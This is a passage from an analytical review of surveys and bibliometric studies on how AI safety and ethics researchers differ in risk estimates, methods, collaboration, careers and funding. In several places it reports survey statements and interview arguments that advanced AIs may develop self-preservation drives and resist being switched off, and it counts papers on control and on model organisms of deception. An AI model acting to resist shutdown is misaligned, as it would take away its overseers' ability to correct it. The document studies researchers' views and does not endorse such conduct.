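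Ratings of seriousness did not differ significantly between the areas, but governance researchers considered the risks more imminent, with an average of 2.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 for technical and 2.12 for sociotechnical researchers. Researchers who gave similar seriousness ratings could still have very different risk estimates, because a five-point scale is coarse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both choose the top rating.

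The areas differed more over methods. For each person and risk, Bo and colleagues calculated how much more useful the person found human methods than the alternatives. They analysed these gaps with a mixed model, a regression that accounts for the same person answering about all four risks.

For a serious risk that is already present, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points higher than the other methods. Technical researchers also preferred human methods, but their preference was 0.32 points smaller than that of sociotechnical researchers. Governance researchers' preference was 0.24 points smaller, though that difference could be due to chance. Whatever the respondent's area, the preference shrank by 0.38 points when the risk was less serious and by 0.33 points when it lay in the future.

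Added together, these figures give a prediction for each risk. For extinction, sociotechnical researchers would prefer human methods by about 0.4 of a point and technical researchers by about 0.1. For the loss of languages, sociotechnical researchers would be almost indifferent, while technical researchers would prefer the other methods by about 0.3. A respondent's area mattered about as much as whether the risk was present or future. This is a real but modest difference in standards of evidence, far from the mutual dismissal that Steinhardt described. Including red-teaming may have hidden some disagreement, since many technical researchers who doubt the value of interviews are happy to use red-teamers.

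Skills explain part of the difference. Technical researchers were more likely than sociotechnical ones to say that uncertainty about how to do human research had held them back (1.9 against 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 4). Cost also matters. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had lost funding for a $300,000 study of people. Researchers in every area said they wanted to do more human research than they did.

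Technical researchers also collaborated less with people in other areas than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Some interviews show how supervisors can keep a student within one discipline. One student said their adviser just wanted to improve on benchmarks and achieve artificial general intelligence. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Another interviewee's mentors opposed research on people altogether. A third, in a highly theoretical group, worried that if she studied people, colleagues would think "I am just here because I'm a woman".

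These accounts seem to conflict with the survey, where concern about career opportunities had the lowest average rating of twelve barriers to human research, at 0.93 out of 4. Lack of time had the highest, at 2.6. Bo and colleagues suggest that career pressure is severe for a few individuals and slight for most. Alternatively, people who accepted their discipline's preferences early may never have felt them as a barrier.

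The team recruited mainly from attendees of one conference, held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two communities together. About 71% of respondents were academics and only seven worked in industry. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably already sympathetic to human research. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research, argue that the true gap between areas must be larger because the sceptics stayed away. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a survey that reached the sceptics.

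### Who writes with whom

If researchers from different backgrounds form separate camps, the separation should be visible in their publications. Roytburg and Miller looked for it in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers into safety and ethics with two lists of keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and labelled authors by the papers they had written. They then linked co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

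They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were to another ethics researcher. The overall share is higher than either because a link between the camps lowers both camps' shares but is counted only once in the overall share. These percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 links were within safety, 36 were within ethics and 17 were between the two. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half the links would have joined people in the same camp.

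The method produces some of that gap, because it labels authors by their papers. Co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels are partly based on the same work. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between labels and papers. The division into camps is also rough, since about half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both lists.

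Few people connect safety and ethics research. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the two fields and arises because a few very well-connected people link the whole network.

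The distances between authors also suggest a milder divide. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. The sample of 3,555 papers included the full proceedings of two ethics conferences and a similar number of safety papers, among them preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both fields. It scored 95.4% of the papers low on both measures,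 a category called disengagement, and only 59 papers high on both. Another 32 papers confronted the other field without trying to combine the two (1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can show only that a paper doesn't discuss a topic. A paper on bias in credit scoring has little reason to discuss whether an AI would resist shutdown. Without similar figures for other neighbouring fields, it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers rated a subset themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings.

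The two fields use different methods. Research that involves affected people in the design of a system appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and most techniques for tracing a model's internal mechanisms appeared only in the safety papers. Yet researchers in both fields doubt what tests can establish. Among the papers that engaged with the other field or combined the concerns of both, about three-quarters from each side asked when a safety claim deserves belief. One safety paper warned that probes might be detecting whether a sentence contains a negation rather than whether it is true. An ethics paper objected that tests of a model's behaviour cannot measure its effect on people.

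Neither analysis measures researchers' beliefs. People write papers together because they share a laboratory, a grant or a supervisor, so co-authors may give risk estimates that differ a hundredfold, while people who have never met may agree completely. Neither team recorded authors' degrees, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether the tension between the fields comes from their different disciplinary origins.

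### Degree subject, gender and preferred agenda

Even a survey that did record degrees would be hard to interpret, because people who studied different subjects also differ in other ways, such as gender. MATS compared the interests of 719 men and women who had applied to its programmes for summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. Interest in interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. MATS suggested that people's backgrounds may explain this, since men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, while women make up about 60% of those in the humanities.

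Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 male applicants have technical degrees and 40 have humanities degrees, while 30 of 100 female applicants have technical degrees and 70 have humanities degrees. Suppose also that half of the technical graduates and a tenth of the humanities graduates prefer interpretability, whatever their gender. Then 34 of the men and 22 of the women will prefer it, although gender makes no difference among people with the same degree. Conversely, if gender influences both what people study and which agenda they like, a comparison of degrees will exaggerate the effect of training. To separate the effects of gender and training, MATS would need to compare men and women within each subject.

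Gender can also affect the choice of method directly. The woman in the theoretical group avoided studying people, the kind of work women are supposed to prefer, because of how colleagues would see her.

Admission rules then strengthen the connection between training and agenda. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the programme received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026. On its track for experimental research, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, machine learning, software and mathematics 35%, and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. Someone who scored 80 out of 100 in every category would total 80 with directly relevant experience, but 64 with distant experience.

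That is a sensible way to find people who can run experiments. It also means that a survey of successful applicants would find that technical training and enthusiasm for experiments go together, even if training had never changed anyone's mind. The admission process seems to have had less effect on the balance of men and women. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 8.3% of 918 men and 7.0% of 430 women met the mentors' standard for summer 2026, a difference that chance could easily explain. Men already outnumbered women by about two to one among applicants.

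## Risk estimates by occupation, employer and familiarity with the arguments

Bo and colleagues found that people who work on AI safety and ethics rate the seriousness of AI's risks about equally, whatever their area. Other teams have surveyed the wider AI profession about catastrophe and compared the answers by occupation. Some found a wide gap between occupations and others found almost none, largely because they compared different groups.

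### Safety researchers against everyone else

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, of whom 111 (about 10%) replied. Most invitations went to researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Others went to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers at the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was doing the project. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

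| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
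| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers' views differ from those of academics and industry staff on most of these statements, while academics and industry staff hold similar views. The three groups differ least on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and much more on whether AGI is near enough to matter and whether people could simply switch it off.

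The safety group had only ten people, according to Field, and seven of them seem to have rated the statements. Every mean for the group is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), as an average of seven ratings would be. By the same reasoning, the industry means come from 14 people and the academic means from 55.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.19, so random variation between groups of seven and 55 would typically produce a gap of about half a point. Between academics and industry staff, the typical gap from chance would be about 0.36, more than the 0.30 that Field found. The survey therefore gives no good evidence that industry staff are less worried than academics.

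A bigger problem is that most of the safety researchers were at a single fellowship, and someone who thinks that people exaggerate catastrophic risks is unlikely to apply for a fellowship devoted to reducing them. Field's comparison confirms that people who work on AI safety tend to accept its premises, but seven people, mostly from one place, can't show how strongly safety researchers in general believe them.

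The statement about overstated risks is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on whose claims the respondent has in mind. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could agree with it after reading people who put it at 90%. Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements like this one, so their answers are not risk estimates.

### Tools and agents

Field argues that these answers reflect two distinct worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off, and talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about it. To find these clusters, Field looked for pairs of answers with a correlation of at least 0.25 and grouped the statements that went together.

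The correlations show that these beliefs tend to go together. People who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to think the risks overstated (r = 0.33) and less likely to expect drives for self-preservation (r = −0.29). But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variance, and it could easily arise without two distinct camps, among people spread along a scale with most of them somewhere in the middle.

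Many respondents held beliefs from both clusters. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are consistent if someone thinks the risk is real but smaller than its loudest advocates claim.

Respondents disagreed more sharply in their written comments. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will destroy humans, and another named the idea that people can turn off AIs that behave badly.

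### Ninety-seven interviews

Field took the nine statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and asked whether two arguments were valid. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates counted researchers as sympathetic if they accepted both.

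Sympathy for the arguments did not depend on whether a researcher worked in academia or industry, but it was associated with academic standing. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of influence equal to the largest number h for which a person has published h papers with at least h citations each. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among the 67 people for whom Gates had data on both. That correlation would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 27 tests, but Gates examined dozens of graphs and correlations, so it may not remain significant after a correction for all of them.

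The area of AI that people worked in also seemed to matter. Researchers in statistical inference and in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error to earn rewards, were more sympathetic than average. Those in computer vision and optimisation were less interested in alignment. A plausible reason is that people in reinforcement learning often see systems pursue goals in unintended ways, while image classifiers don't pursue goals at all. But the 97 people were spread over many areas, so each group was small, and Gates describes this part of the analysis as chaotic and warns against trusting it.

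Almost no one was concerned unless they believed that AGI would happen. This fits Field's results, in which safety researchers were much more likely than the others to think that existing methods could produce AGI. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how capable AI will become.

Accepting the arguments was different from being willing to consider working on alignment. People wanted to know which alignment problems were close to their current research and skills. Gates suspects that many heard the question about working on alignment as "Is my research flexible enough to include a project like this?" Academics were slightly more willing than industry researchers, although the two groups were equally sympathetic.

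### Larger surveys find little difference between occupations

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on 738 respondents in 2022 (a 17% response rate) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

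On a more direct question about extinction, the median answer was 5% in both academia and industry. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, two groups could share that median even if one had many more people at 30%. Still, a large gap between the typical academic and the typical company researcher would have shown up in the medians.

Estimates varied more by the region where people took their first degree than by their sector. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. They also expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

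Grace and colleagues did not find the link with academic standing that Gates found. The table gives the share of each group that put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51.4% |
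| At least 20 years in their current field | 48.0% |

Citations make almost no difference to how worried researchers are, and those with long experience are, if anything, slightly less worried. This may be compatible with Gates's result, because Gates asked whether an argument was valid, and a senior researcher could accept the argument and still think the outcome unlikely. The pattern in Gates's smaller sample may also have been due to chance.

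The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives the strongest evidence that broad occupation matters little. The panel tracks its members' forecasts every month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It began in 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

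For the first three rounds, the institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress than another. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, were statistically significant. The institute considers this similar to what chance would produce and concludes that the four groups predict much the same future, although individual experts disagree widely. It adds that this casts doubt on the popular beliefs that economists are sceptical about AI progress and that employees of AI companies are unusually confident of fast gains.

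Chance would produce about 20 significant results in 408 tests, so 32 is somewhat high. A count that high would be rare if the tests were independent, but they involve the same people answering related questions, which makes unusual counts more common. The tests could also miss moderate differences, because a comparison between two groups of 76 people has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 0.45 standard deviations. There may therefore be small differences between the occupations, but no large and consistent ones.

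This is consistent with Field's result. Field found no clear difference between academics and industry staff either, and the panel has no separate group of safety researchers. The panel's questions were also about how fast AI would advance and spread, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about the danger.

The panel also provides little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. Only 20 of the 76 people from industry worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to compare one employer with another. The heads of such companies make bolder forecasts than the panel, but their public forecasts are a poor guide to what their staff believe. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. The median expert on the panel, asked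 in spring 2026 about a somewhat narrower definition of AGI, expected it in 2050.

### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, then assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

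| AI-related catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute compares experts with superforecasters and the public but doesn't divide these forecasts by the experts' occupation. The forecasts do depend heavily on the speed of progress. Suppose two researchers both accept the median estimates for 2100, but one gives slow progress a 90% chance and rapid progress 10%, while the other does the reverse. Ignoring intermediate speeds, their overall estimates would be 2.8% and 9.2%, a more than threefold difference, even though they agree about how dangerous a given kind of AI is.

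In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

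### Why the numbers differ so much

The groups with the highest estimates are usually those whose members joined because they were worried. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

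| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI authors, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% |
| 655 AI authors, 2023 | AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
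| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The attendees' median estimate is five times that of the AI authors who answered a similar question. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the guests were selected for such views, which is natural at a meeting about existential risk. Even so, their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

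The wording could explain part of the difference. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so attendees could include other risks, such as nuclear war, in their estimates. People also understood "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought wouldn't necessarily make the future bad.

Wording affected the AI authors' answers too. The team randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control of AI and 5% for the version about AI advances in general. Logically, the first figure should not be higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a specific route to disaster probably makes it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment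 in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events with their odds.

Researchers can also misread their own questions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave rapid AI progress a 23% chance by 2030. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. As a reader pointed out, those are different quantities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. The institute corrected the report.

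People in the same profession appear far more optimistic when asked about AI's overall effect. In the panel's spring 2026 round, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Among the AI authors in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or something equally bad.

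Finally, each team defined an expert differently. Field accepted anyone with a year of professional machine learning experience or one published paper. Grace and colleagues required a recent paper at a leading venue, and the panel's organisers looked for prominent people in four professions. A good definition doesn't guarantee a representative sample. Grace and colleagues compared the careers of people who had and hadn't replied, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who had. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited.

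### Does knowing the arguments make people worried?

Several of these studies found that people who know more about AI safety are more worried about AI. Field measured familiarity most directly, by asking respondents how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms. The safety terms included scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) and instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on).

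Field's abstract states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the paper's table shows that 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. In the same table, 63% had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so the share who had heard of it must be above 37%. Most respondents lacked a working knowledge of the idea, but far fewer were completely ignorant of it than the abstract suggests.

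People who knew the term "scalable oversight" better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23) or that we can always turn AIs off (r = −0.30). Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The size of this difference is uncertain because the first group had only about 20 people, three of whom agreed.

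These correlations are fragile. Field tested familiarity with three safety terms against five beliefs, which makes 15 tests. With just over 80 respondents, a correlation would have to reach about 0.32 to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, and none did. Familiarity with the most basic term, "the AI alignment problem", was hardly related to any of the beliefs, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.04.

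By contrast, people who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical model used in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI too far away to worry about (r = 0.28). This correlation was stronger than any Field reports between that belief and familiarity with a safety term. Each term probably identifies people from a particular community, who share opinions as well as vocabulary. If the safety-term results were instead taken as evidence that sceptics need to learn about AI safety, this one could equally be taken as evidence that worried people need to learn more statistics.

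Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, learning about the research makes people more concerned. For example, someone who hasn't heard the argument about shutdown might assume that an AI can simply be switched off, then change their mind on hearing why that might not work.

The opposite explanation is that people study the arguments because they are already worried. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are already worried about AI, and that 60% of them read up on safety, compared with 15% of the others. That gives 120 worried readers and 120 unworried ones. Half of the readers are worried, compared with about 11% of non-readers, even though reading changed nobody's mind. The familiarity scale would exaggerate this effect, because someone who glanced at the arguments and found them silly would never learn the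 terms well.

In Grace and colleagues' data, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The team notes that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but people may also think about it because they are concerned. The paper also reports a much larger difference that looks like an error. According to one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table lists that group's median as 5%, which is impossible if most of its members answered above 10%.

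Experiments can separate the two readings, because the researcher decides who learns what. Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the nine statements again. Three passages were warnings: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technology in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a comparison text, a *Wired* article about preventing the malicious use of AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no passage had a statistically significant effect.

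Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews resist change. It is weak evidence, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. If answers before and after reading correlated at 0.7, groups of that size would reliably show a difference between two passages only if it was about 0.8 points or more. That is almost half the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether risks are overstated, and a lot to expect from five minutes of reading.

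Gates's interviews gave people much longer to consider the arguments. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new in their work because of it. Oddly, none of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. People who reported a change of mind at the time were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (rank correlation 0.49).

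This suggests that hearing the arguments can change what researchers think, which supports the first reading. But Gates asked only whether the effect had lasted, not whether it had made them more or less worried. The researchers were answering the person who had spent up to an hour explaining the arguments to them, so some may have been polite. Gates also had no comparison group to show how many would have changed their views over those months anyway.

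A stronger test would offer such a conversation to randomly chosen researchers and later ask everyone, including those who never had one, for a risk estimate. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

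## Which agendas employers, funders and careers reward

Two researchers who give the same risk estimate may still work on different agendas, partly because different kinds of work bring different rewards. Work may lead to a job, a grant, a conference paper or more respect from colleagues, and these rewards often but not always go together. Someone who tests whether a new model can break into computer networks may find a job easily but struggle to publish the results, because they go out of date when the next model appears. A mathematician who proves a theorem about idealised agents may be admired by a few dozen theorists but find no employer interested in the work.

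### What AI companies publish and what they leave to others

The safety papers that companies publish give a rough idea of what they hire people to do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best. Improving the use of human feedback in training accounted for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. The companies had published nothing on control or on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and only one paper on "model organisms", which are simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour on which researchers can test safety techniques.

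Companies keep some research secret, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from each kind of work. A good safety record attracts customers and staff, some research helps a company comply with regulations, and some makes its products more useful. The clearest example of research that improves products is training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. The team expected companies to have little reason to expand their work on model organisms, on interactions between AI systems, or on "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove formally that a system will behave in certain ways. Progress on these would probably be slow unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for it.

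The analysis deliberately leaves out the values of the people in charge, although the founders of all three companies said reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive. The incentives are therefore hard to test, because a sincerely worried company and a purely commercial one could both have good reasons to publish a paper on human feedback.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared companies with universities. They gathered 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of the four authors received half a paper. By this count, safety and reliability made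 up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' generative AI papers as a whole were also cited more, averaging 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities.

The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, and left most research on ethics and bias to universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The team blames commercial incentives, since a company that documents harm from its own product risks lawsuits and regulation. It also blames an "ideology" of existential risk, in which the danger comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it.

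The university figure weakens the commercial explanation. Academics usually have no chatbot business to protect, yet 94% of their papers didn't cover these topics either. Unless companies influence what academics study, profit can explain only the difference between the companies' 4% and the universities' 6%.

The individual topics fit the commercial explanation better. Hallucinations and other factual or coding errors make a product less useful to customers, and about 1.6% of company papers mentioned them, twice the share among university papers (0.8%). The other topics together appeared in about 3.0% of company papers and 5.4% of university papers. Many of the matching papers were not about safety. The language model classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research, so the 4% and 6% overstate the amount of safety work in these areas.

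Counts like these can also mislead about a company's priorities. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. In this count, safety's share of publications had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. Another objected that companies rarely publish the research that improves their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction of the total effort goes into safety.

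### What conferences accept

A much larger count covers everyone who publishes at the three main machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 by title and abstract, and counted 2,328 as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so an academic career in safety is far more feasible than it was. The table compares these papers with the 80 that Delaney and colleagues found, although the categories match only roughly.

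| Area | Company safety papers, 2022–24 | Conference safety papers, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, human feedback and scalable oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |

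Interpretability does well in both columns. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it suits universities because researchers can do it without the largest models and it produces publishable papers. Tests for dangerous capabilities are much less common at conferences, probably because many appear in reports and blog posts instead. Theory is also uncommon. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason, accounted for 27 papers, about 1% of the total.

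Only about 600 of these papers had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the compilers' list of those specialising in safety. The largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, or about 5%. The true figures are somewhat higher because the search missed some links, but most authors evidently chose their topics without a grant from a dedicated safety funder. Such funders may still have had an indirect effect by paying for early work that others then imitated.

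### Who pays for research outside the companies

Funding for safety research has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven philanthropic funders, of which these are the five largest.

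| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the total in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Its estimate of Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding is higher than the funder's own figure, perhaps because the compiler added up public grants from two funds with a wider remit.

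Dividing 1 by the sum of the funders' squared shares gives the number of equal donors that would make philanthropic funding equally concentrated. That number is about 1.8 for 2025 and about 2.6 for 2026. The real concentration may be higher, because some money appears twice in the list and some funds share donors. For example, Dustin Moskovitz is a main donor to Coefficient Giving and is also helping to start one of the smaller funds. But the bulletin leaves out governments, which pay for safety research through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and the companies' spending on their own teams.

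Funding can be concentrated in one organisation without a single opinion deciding every grant. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Different grantmakers can therefore back different agendas, but a researcher's prospects can depend on the judgement of just two people.

The largest recent grants don't simply follow what conferences accept. Redwood Research, which pioneered control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, although the conferences had accepted only nine papers on control in eight years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to expand "rigorous alignment research". Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to encourage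 top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman's standing in mathematics presumably counted for a lot, since the grant can hardly have been a reward for results in AI safety.

### What colleagues consider promising

AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers is the best available evidence on what earns respect within the field. Respondents considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions, followed by ways of correcting current models, such as removing deception or editing a model's goals. They were less enthusiastic about plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory work. They also guessed accurately how the community would rank these directions, so a newcomer could easily learn which choices colleagues would approve of.

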